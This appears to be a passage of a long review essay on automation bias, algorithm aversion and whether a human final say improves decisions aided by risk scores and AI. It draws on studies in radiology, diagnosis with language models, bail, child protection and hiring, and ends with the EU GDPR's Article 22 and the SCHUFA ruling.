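A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70 percent of the time. The least experienced group did worse, because they caught few of the wrong suggestions and rejected some of the right ones. The most experienced group scored barely above 70 percent. These figures probably exaggerate the danger in a real clinic, since no patient's health was at stake in the study and systems in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

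Errors of omission, in which people miss something that the AI failed to flag, can be just as serious. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers typically found 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they used the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

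The mammography trial of more than 100,000 women that Topol cites is more reassuring about a real screening programme. The rate of cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. A higher rate with AI would be expected if radiologists had overlooked many cancers because the AI did not mark them. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. The radiologists may still have missed some unmarked cancers, but AI helped them find at least as many others.

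### Doctors with a language model

When screening software marks a spot on an image, a radiologist can look at it again. A language model gives a diagnosis and an argument for it, and Sánchez suggests that checking the argument takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis.

Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a randomised trial of how well doctors notice wrong advice from AI, and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to use recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three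 of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of the participants in each group used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

The physicians who received some wrong advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Half of the advice the first group received was wrong, so if their other cases were unaffected, the gap on the cases with wrong advice was about 28 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was also right less often, in 76.1 percent of cases compared with 90.5 percent.

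The training did not prevent this, but the trial cannot show whether it helped because there was no untrained group, as Sánchez points out. There was also no group without AI, so the 14 points include both the harm of being misled and the benefit lost by not getting a right recommendation. For example, a hypothetical doctor might score 70 percent alone, 85 percent with right advice and 57 percent with wrong advice. A trial like this one would record a 28-point loss, although the wrong advice left her only 13 points worse off than no advice.

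Other experiments do compare wrong advice with no advice, as the eye-tracking study did for unmarked cancers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI, and much more accurate with correct advice. So at least some of the loss in the Pakistani trial probably came from wrong advice misleading people.

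Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that wrong information from a colleague would have the same effect. Sánchez cites an experiment that supports them. Physicians received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. The trial is therefore evidence that advice easily misleads doctors, not that they are especially susceptible to advice from machines. A hospital that replaced its system with a second doctor would still have the problem. But a doctor asks a colleague about only some of her patients, while she might consult a system about all of them, and the system might give the same wrong advice to doctors at many other hospitals.

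Doctors do not always adopt what a chatbot writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared the clinical notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence that the physicians were not just copying the chatbot's assessments. However, the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial could not measure how many the physicians would have caught.

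### A warning about the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried to reduce the bias. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Unlike in the first trial, all the physicians received the flawed advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

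The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the effect could be large or very small. It is also unclear which part of the warning helped, since the same group received both parts.

The result does not show that the physicians became better at finding errors themselves. A doctor could have improved her score by distrusting ChatGPT whenever the light was red, without working out what was wrong with the recommendation. She would then be relying on the language models behind the light instead of ChatGPT, which helps when those models detect the mistake. If they all learned the same mistake from the same kind of records, the light could be green for a wrong answer.

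### Seeing the answer first

Researchers led by Orson Xu at Columbia University compared doctors with laypeople in a study published in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the university's biomedical informatics department, describes how nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. With these explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13 percent when the AI was right and fell by about 21 percent when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the tool helps laypeople on average only when

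13 × share of right answers > 21 × share of wrong answers,

which means it has to be right more than about 62 percent of the time.

The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Medical students were more likely than experienced physicians to defer to wrong advice. Xu interprets this to mean that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while people with less experience treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

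This seems to conflict with the trial in Pakistan, but the tasks were different. A physician looking at a skin condition can check the AI's answer against the picture, while a written case may leave her with several plausible diagnoses and no such check. The physicians in the two studies may also have differed in experience, since the Pakistani trial accepted doctors with only provisional registration.

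Physicians and laypeople also deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when the AI's explanation came first. A physician who sees the AI's answer before studying the case has no opinion to compare it with, and may look mainly for signs that it is right.

Courts may have the same problem when time is short. The judge who told Esthappan he went straight to the score when in a hurry would see the prediction before thinking much about the defendant. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on an AI's initial suggestion when they had less time to decide.

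### Rejecting advice that would help

People can also trust a system too little. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion: people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it did better than humans overall. A forecaster who gives up on a formula after one bad prediction, but forgives her own worse record, will make more mistakes.

Doctors may similarly fail to benefit from useful advice. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers suggested that physicians had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test either explanation. In a review search updated in August 2026, Sánchez found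 no other eligible randomised trial that compared physicians with and without AI on open-ended diagnosis.

In the emissions experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably and were more accurate than those who favoured automation, so not all distrust should be treated as aversion. Their scepticism helped because there were errors to find. With a system that is nearly always right, the same scepticism would slow them down and could lead them to replace good answers with bad ones.

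The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite research finding that people who see a system's strengths before its weaknesses rely on it more and make more errors, whereas seeing it fail can put them off. The difficulty of the task and a person's knowledge of AI also affect which tendency is stronger.

Another possible reason is that people compare a system's advice with their own first impression, which may have little to do with whether the advice is right. In a constructed example, a doctor sees 100 patients with the help of a system. She immediately forms a firm opinion about 50 of them and never changes it. She is right about 35 of these patients, while the system is right about 45. She has no firm opinion about the other 50 and always accepts the system's advice. The system is right about 40 of them, and she could have caught six of its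 ten errors by reading the file.

| Policy | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Keep firm opinions and otherwise accept the advice | 75 |
| Always accept the advice | 85 |
| Accept the advice over firm opinions and otherwise check the file | 91 |

The doctor makes ten wrong decisions because of algorithm aversion and another six because of automation bias. Telling her to trust the system more would help with the first kind of error but not the second, and telling her to trust it less would do the reverse. She needs to know when her own opinion is better than the system's, which is difficult without feedback.

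### Why judges override so often

Judges appear to behave very differently from the radiologists and physicians in these experiments. The Dane County judge overrode about a quarter of the recommendations, and judges in Utah overrode about half.

Part of the difference comes from what researchers measure. The experiments measure how people respond to wrong advice, but an override rate measures how often a judge rejects advice, whether right or wrong. A judge can reject a lot of advice and still follow many wrong recommendations. Suppose 20 out of 100 recommendations are wrong and a judge overrides 25 of the 100 at random. On average, she will reject five wrong recommendations and 20 right ones, and follow the other 15 wrong ones.

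Judges can also override a recommendation without noticing a mistake in it, for example because the charge is too minor to justify bail or because they fear blame if a release goes wrong. That fear could explain why most of the Utah overrides were stricter than the recommendation. Physicians in a diagnostic experiment have no such reasons to reject a correct answer.

Bail judges also have less opportunity than radiologists to build trust in the system. A radiologist who sees the software mark an obvious tumour learns at once that it was right, but a judge rarely gets such feedback. With the PSA, the judge can also read the criminal history behind the score and decide that an old missed hearing should count for little.

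But judges are open to influence. Albright found that in Kentucky, lenient recommendations considerably increased lenient decisions in marginal cases. Judges might follow a recommendation when they are undecided and override it when they already have a strong view, like the doctor in the constructed example. Judges who often override recommendations could therefore still show automation bias when they have no firm opinion.

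### When the system is switched off

People who rely on a system for long enough may become worse at working without it. Recht worries about this, and a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues offers some of the first direct evidence. They examined four endoscopy centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to mark possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous.

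The researchers looked only at procedures in which the doctors did not use AI. In the three months before the centres introduced it, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4 percent. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors. One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them.

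However, the centres did not introduce AI at random. The mix of patients who had procedures without it may have changed, or the decline may have been seasonal. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts. Sánchez found no other study that measured loss of skill directly, so nobody knows whether radiologists or judges are affected in the same way.

Even if the decline is real, AI may improve detection overall. In a 2020 trial by Repici and colleagues, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If a clinic gained those 14.4 points in procedures with AI and lost six points in procedures without it, its overall detection rate would rise as long as it used AI in more than about 30 percent of procedures. The two studies took place in different clinics, so this is only a rough estimate.

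The average does not measure whether doctors are losing skill, which matters for an advisory system. The doctor is there partly to find what the AI misses, and she needs her unaided skill to do that. A hospital's results could improve every year while its doctors become less able to notice when the system fails. If they lose enough of that ability, leaving the final decision to them will offer patients little protection.

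### When nobody agrees which advice is wrong

To measure whether people catch errors, researchers have to know which advice is wrong. In the first Pakistani trial, they planted errors that "should be identifiable by trained doctors", according to the trial's public record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. The scoring plan in the university's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gave one point for a reasonable first-choice diagnosis and two for the most correct one. Reviewers could use this scale because the researchers had settled the right answers in advance.

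The participants also had something to check the advice against. The students in the flight simulator had other gauges, the radiologists had the mammogram, and the physicians had the details of the case. When the training data is contested, the person deciding may have no independent evidence. A bail judge's file, for instance, comes largely from the same police as the arrest records, so it may contain nothing that contradicts the score.

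Disputed labels could make automation bias worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to an AI when its output was harder to verify independently. A disputed label is very hard to verify because even the eventual outcome may not settle whether it was right, as when a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support.

People can miss errors even when they see the outcomes. DHInsights reports an experiment in which a treatment did not change how often patients healed, and doctors failed to notice although they had the evidence. They were no better than laypeople at identifying the AI's classification errors. This is a trade-press account of a simulated task, but it suggests that better records alone would not make people notice bad advice.

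The dispute over the data also affects how researchers classify an override. A judge who discounts a high risk score because she thinks it reflects heavy policing may look algorithm-averse to researchers who evaluate her decisions against arrests, even if she has caught an error. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about medicine in *Over-Relying on Reliance*. They want researchers to look beyond how much doctors trust a system, how much they rely on it and how well they perform the system's own task.

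Researchers can still test whether people notice some mistakes. For example, they could add another man's conviction to a fictional defendant's record and count how many judges notice that it does not belong there. In Allegheny County, call workers often disregarded risk scores that a technical fault had miscalculated, but those scores were not what the tool was designed to produce. It is much harder to test whether a judge would notice that a correctly calculated score misstates a defendant's chance of committing a crime, because researchers would first have to know that chance.

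## Whether a human final say improves decisions

A person with the final say can correct a system's mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. Whether this improves decisions depends on how often each happens and how much each matters. A complete test compares three arrangements on the same kind of case: the person alone, the system alone, and the person deciding with the system's advice. The test also needs a label to treat as the right answer. Researchers have used arrests and missed hearings for judges, removal from the home for child protection workers, and length of employment for hiring managers, and their results depend partly on the label chosen.

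### Counting a judge's errors in Wisconsin

The Dane County trial compared the judge's decisions with and without a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The records show only how each defendant behaved under the decision the judge made, a problem called selective labels. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that the trial data is still enough to tell whether the printout changed the number of mistakes.

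They count two kinds of error. One is a release on a promise that ends in a new arrest, which the court can observe. The other is needless bail, meaning cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, which the court cannot observe. But the last digit of the case number decided who got a printout, so the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a promise should be about the same in both groups. If the judge correctly releases more of them in one group, fewer are left to receive needless bail:

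change in needless bail = −(change in correct releases).

This works as long as the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision. The early results Imai and colleagues published in 2020 are enough for a rough calculation.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a promise, new arrest | 211 | 202 |
| Released on a promise, no new arrest | 494 | 503 |
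| Cash bail | 238 | 243 |

With the printout, releases that ended in an arrest fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent of cases. Correct releases rose from 52.4 to 53.1 percent, so needless bail fell by 0.7 points. In total, errors fell by about 1.7 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce in a trial of this size. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either kind of error, whether they scored the judge's decisions by new arrests, violent arrests or missed hearings.

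The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 75 percent of cases when the judge had seen it and about 70 percent when the judge had not. So most of the agreement would have happened anyway, and a low override rate does not show that a judge is following the advice.

The full trial ran until the end of 2019, with two more years of follow-up. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, for example, 45 percent were released on a promise when the printout was available and 58 percent when it was not. But the printout did not significantly change new arrests (28 percent of defendants with it and 27 percent without), missed hearings, violent arrests, days in jail or measures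 of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people scored as high risk for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people scored as low risk. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave if released on a promise but not if given cash bail. If that is right, even perfect advice could have changed the outcome for at most 50 defendants in 1,000.

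This second explanation also raises a problem with how the trial counted errors. A release counted as a mistake if the defendant was arrested again. But if he would also have been arrested after paying bail, requiring bail would not have prevented the arrest.

### The recommendation on its own

Ben-Michael and colleagues' finding that the PSA alone would have made more errors than the judge depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted, so they calculated how much needless bail must count, relative to a wrong release, for the judge to be clearly better. For missed hearings, the judge was clearly better if one case of needless bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as one missed hearing. For violent arrests, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data were inconclusive. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

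One reason is that the recommendations were strict. In the group without the printout, the PSA would have recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge set it in about 25 percent. The county could have made the recommendations more lenient by changing only the table that converts scores into release conditions. The comparison is therefore better evidence against that table than against using any score to decide.

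The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judge. Newer models may do better, especially when given more text, as GPT-5's results on parole transcripts suggest.

Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best way to combine the judge and the PSA. They found it was best to show the judge the recommendation only when a defendant had fairly high scores for both missed hearings and new crime, as well as a flag for violence. Even this would have lowered the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

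### The same score in Utah

In Utah, the judges were stricter than the PSA. Imai and colleagues report that judges without the printout set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7 percent of all cases, compared with 46.1 percent for judges who had it. With the printout, the share of defendants released without bail rose from about 18 to 24 percent. The score therefore led to more releases in Utah, although it had led to more bail for high-scoring defendants in Wisconsin.

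Whether showing judges the score improves their decisions depends on how much harm cash bail does. In a hypothetical example, seeing the score leads judges to release five more people in every 100 without bail, and one of those five has a new arrest that bail would have prevented. The advice is worthwhile if a bail order does more than a fifth as much harm as an arrest, so someone who puts the harm at a tenth would reject the advice, and someone who puts it at a third would welcome it.

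The Utah results follow this pattern. The more weight Imai and colleagues gave to the harm of bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA were rated better, though the result was ambiguous for many other combinations of values. The researchers counted an arrest or citation for an offence that could lead to jail as a new crime, and a court warrant as a missed hearing. Better records of crime would make the count of arrests more accurate, but people would still disagree about how harmful bail is.

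### Good and bad overrides

These trials measure the average effect of advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether some judges in a large mid-Atlantic city override an algorithm better than others. The judges receive a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed hearings and one for new arrests. The paper compares each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

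Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again, a failure rate of 20 percent. If the algorithm released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores and 14 of them failed, its failure rate would be 17.5 percent, so the judge's choices would have raised the rate by 2.5 points. A judge who followed the algorithm's ranking but released fewer people than it recommended would have the same failure rate as the algorithm at that level of release. Comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same number of releases therefore separates how well judges pick people from how many they release.

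To estimate what jailed defendants would have done, the researchers used the close-to-random assignment of cases to judges. They estimated that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. If they had instead assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, the share who did worse could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random choices. Overall, the judges' discretion raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

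The better judges had about as much experience as the others and similar demographics and political affiliations, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar recorded facts. The main difference seems to have been how they used private information.

To test this, the researchers built another algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The weaker judges did worse than the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, just as most of the clinicians in Goldberg's study did worse than formulas fitted to their diagnoses. The better judges did better than the predictions, which suggests they were using helpful information that wasn't in the recorded facts.

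The researchers found that the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from pretrial officers, which predict more. They relied more on money bail, while the better judges more often ordered counselling or drug treatment. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in their failure rate.

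In a survey, the weaker judges placed far more importance than the better judges on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. This is only suggestive, because judges may not know or admit what influences them. But courts could teach judges to consider some of these factors, for example by checking whether a defendant can afford bail before setting it.

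The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests. A court knows directly whether someone missed a hearing, so flaws in arrest data as a record of crime cannot explain the weaker judges' results. The law in that city also directs bail judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings or new arrests, so they had less reason than most officials to override a score to pursue some other aim.

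The study does not contradict the Wisconsin results. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from local cases, and Angelova and colleagues compared the tool with judges at the same release rate. The Dane County study compared the judge with a stricter recommendation, based on a score that seems to have ranked local defendants poorly. Whether a judge should be able to overrule a tool depends on both the judge and the tool.

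A court could try to let only its better judges override the system. Experience does not show which judges are better, so the court would have to measure each judge's record. That takes many cases and an agreed label to compare decisions against, and a new judge would have no record.

### Sentencing and supervision

Overrides are harder to assess at sentencing, where judges also pursue aims that a risk score leaves out. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges receive a risk score for some people convicted of non-violent offences. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high risk. Courts have long given young people milder sentences because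 they consider them less to blame.

If reoffending is the label, a short sentence for a high-risk nineteen-year-old looks like a mistake. But a judge may accept the forecast and still give the short sentence because she thinks the defendant deserves less punishment. Stevenson and Doleac's result is therefore good evidence that a risk score may not reduce crime when its advice conflicts with another aim of sentencing, but weak evidence that judges predict badly.

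Overrides are easier to test in offender risk assessment, because assessors change the forecast itself. An assessor fills in a points-based tool, which places the offender in a risk category, and can then move the offender to a different one. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) collected 21 studies of eight such tools. In the studies that analysed overridden offenders separately, the AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.638 to 0.711 and 0.540 to 0.646, barely overlap.

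This evidence is more direct than the older comparisons of experts and formulas, because the assessors knew the tool's result and chose which cases to change. On average, they did not manage to limit their overrides to cases where they knew a decisive fact that the tool did not account for.

However, the change of category may itself have affected whether people reoffended. Suppose an officer moves a man into a higher risk category because he has started drinking again, and the man gets closer supervision and treatment and does not reoffend. The officer's warning then appears in the records as an error, although it may have prevented an offence. The meta-analysis gives good reason to limit overrides meant only to improve a forecast, but it cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from bad judgement.

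### Child protection

Child protection call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than these assessors in one respect: they were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some scores. The workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a score for the child's risk of removal from home. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported the finding in 2020 after comparing the scores that workers saw with those the system should have produced.

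One possible explanation is that workers had other information about the family, such as the caller's account and the county's own files. A score that clashed with all of this would have been easier to doubt.

This study treated the system's own corrected score as the correct answer. It therefore shows that workers can protect families from a technical fault, but not that they can correct a flaw in the model or its training data.

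A 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues examined racial disparity in the same county. If workers had followed the score alone in choosing which reports to investigate, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points. Under their actual decisions, it was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they considered a family's wider situation and made allowances for what the score left out.

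Cheng and colleagues' result is a good reason to expect larger disparities if the county automated the decision, but it does not show which decisions were right. If callers report Black families for problems they would ignore in white families, the workers' overrides spare some families a needless investigation. But if some of the children in the dismissed reports were in real danger, the smaller gap came partly from leaving them without help. Investigation rates alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

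It is also hard to judge from later outcomes whether a human final say improves decisions. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) examined whether the score increased the share of higher-risk children whom workers investigated, and whether investigators then took further action. They also examined later reports and removals from home. A model classifies children as higher risk, investigators decide whether to take further action, and officials and courts decide on removals. None of these measures directly records whether a child came to harm, so all of them may share the faults of the records that trained the score.

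### Hiring

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated how promising each applicant was, but managers could still hire someone with a lower rating over someone with a higher one. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed in the job about 15 percent longer. The main result, as Angelova and colleagues summarise it, is that managers who more often overrode the recommendations ended up with worse hires.

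The label in this study was how long a worker stayed. That suits jobs with high turnover, where the firm pays to replace everyone who leaves, and the firm has reliable records of when each person left. But a manager might reject a steady applicant and hire someone who is excellent with customers, though likely to leave sooner. By the study's measure that is a poor hire, even if the firm might be glad to have had her for a year.

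The finding also concerns managers who overrode often, so it doesn't show that every override was a mistake. A manager who made two exceptions a year for unusual applicants might have chosen both well. But the hires of managers who made many exceptions didn't stay longer than other managers' hires, as they should have if those managers had generally used good private information.

### Doctors who depart from the advice

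Doctors have been overriding written guidelines for much longer than they have been overriding AI, with mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't fit, or they may be overconfident about their own families' treatment. How often they follow guidelines does not show which explanation is right.

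Whether AI advice improves a doctor's decisions seems to depend on what information the doctor has. In a 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues, an algorithm's predictions did not increase the chance of a correct decision on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. The large mammography trial described earlier has since found that radiologists with AI detect more cancers than those without it.

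The choice of label matters in medicine too. In the 2026 Kenyan trial, the language model's advice improved clinicians' scores based on their records, but researchers found no effect on treatment failure.

### What 106 experiments found

In laboratory experiments, researchers can give the same tasks to people, to an AI system and to people using the system. Field studies rarely test all three. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 such experiments from 74 papers, with 370 separate results.

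They compared results with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
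| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Supporters of human control can accurately cite the first finding, and critics can accurately cite the second. The first is more relevant to an organisation that must keep a person in charge, and the second to one that is free to choose between the person and the system.

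The last two rows explain much of the disagreement. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but keeping a person in charge lost some of the AI's advantage when the AI was better. The combination also did worse than the better of the two on tasks with a fixed set of options, such as bail decisions (g = −0.27). On creative tasks, such as writing or making images, it did somewhat better than either alone (g = 0.19), but that gain was not statistically significant.

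Neither explanations nor confidence levels from the AI made a significant difference. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the parts of the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but three experiments are too few to establish a benefit.

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most tested systems much weaker than those now available. Later results fit the same pattern. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than physicians who could use it. In Zeltzer's study of real online visits, physicians who could see the AI's recommendations made worse ones than the AI did. As systems improve, more tasks will fall into the last row of the table.

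The results also varied widely between experiments. Many experiments used volunteers recruited online, who may be worse than professionals at judging advice. The researchers needed known right answers to score decisions, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about tasks where the answer is disputed. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed a similar set of experiments and found that most gave the person and the model the same information. Such experiments may understate what people can add when they have information the model lacks, such as what a judge might learn at a hearing or a caseworker on a home visit.

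### What a pair needs in order to beat both members

A person and an AI system together can decide better than either alone only if they make different mistakes and the person can tell often enough which of them is right.

The constructed table below shows 100 yes-or-no decisions. The system is right in 80 of them and the person in 70.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
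| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

They agree in 62 cases and disagree in 38. Someone who always picked the right answer when they disagreed would be right 94 times. Let t be the share of the 24 cases in which the person accepts the system's correct answer, and u the share of the 14 in which she keeps her own. The number of correct decisions is then

56 + 24t + 14u.

If she always accepts the system's answer, t is 1, u is 0 and the result is 80. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree gives 75 on average. If she accepts the system's answer in 20 of the 24 cases and keeps her own in 9 of the 14, the pair is right 85 times and beats both members. In general, the pair does better than the system alone only if

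14u > 24(1 − t),

which means that her correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones.

The first condition fails if the 14 is zero, because a person who is never right when the system is wrong cannot improve its decisions, however carefully she reads its advice. People who have different information from the system are more likely to make different mistakes, so the neonatal nurses who noticed signs missing from the records would complement a system better than a judge who reads the same file it does. Two models trained on the same records may share too many errors to check each other well.

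The second condition is harder to meet. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two experiments, one on spotting fake hotel reviews and the other on identifying birds in photographs. One research team ran both, using similar participants, the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time.

| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |

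Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. A rough estimate of the difference assumes that people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, and that people kept any answer they and the AI agreed on. By this estimate, when only one of them was right, people chose correctly about 60 percent of the time for hotel reviews and 86 percent for birds. Always trusting the AI would have been right in 69 percent of those cases for hotel reviews, so people lost accuracy by deciding case by case. For birds, always trusting themselves would have been right in only 61 percent, so deciding case by case made them much more accurate.

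The mid-Atlantic judges fit the same explanation. Most had private information but could not tell when it was more useful than the score, while the best 10 percent could.

When the label is disputed, nobody can fill in the table with confidence. Suppose the constructed decisions are predictions of whether a defendant will commit a crime, and the court scores them against arrests. Suppose also that in 6 of the 24 cases that seem to favour the system, the person predicted a crime, the system did not, and the defendant committed one that the police never solved. If the other records are accurate, the person was right in 76 cases and the system in 74, although the court's figures give them 70 and 80. Each time the person stood by their prediction in one of those six cases, the court would count a correct override as a mistake. A court that used these figures to decide which judges may override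 the system could take that power from the judge who was better at recognising unrecorded crime.

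## What the law requires of human reviewers

Many laws restrict decisions made by a computer alone or require a person to check the result. These laws rest on the assumption that giving a person the final say improves decisions, though researchers are still studying when it does. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that American policymakers are quickly making human oversight their default safeguard for AI in government.

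### When a computer has made the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

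The word "solely" leaves a loophole. If a computer rejects a loan application and a clerk then presses a button, the bank can claim that a person decided.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, similarly said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. It was responding to a woman known in court as OQ, who had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose which facts it had used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy.

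The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

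A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on this factual finding about what banks do. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one lender but not at another. The finding is also weaker evidence of the score's influence than it looks, because a loan officer who read the same payment history might refuse most low-scoring applicants without the score. Similarly, the Dane County judge mostly agreed with the PSA's recommendations even without seeing them. To measure how strongly a bank draws on a score, a regulator would have to find out what the bank decides without it.

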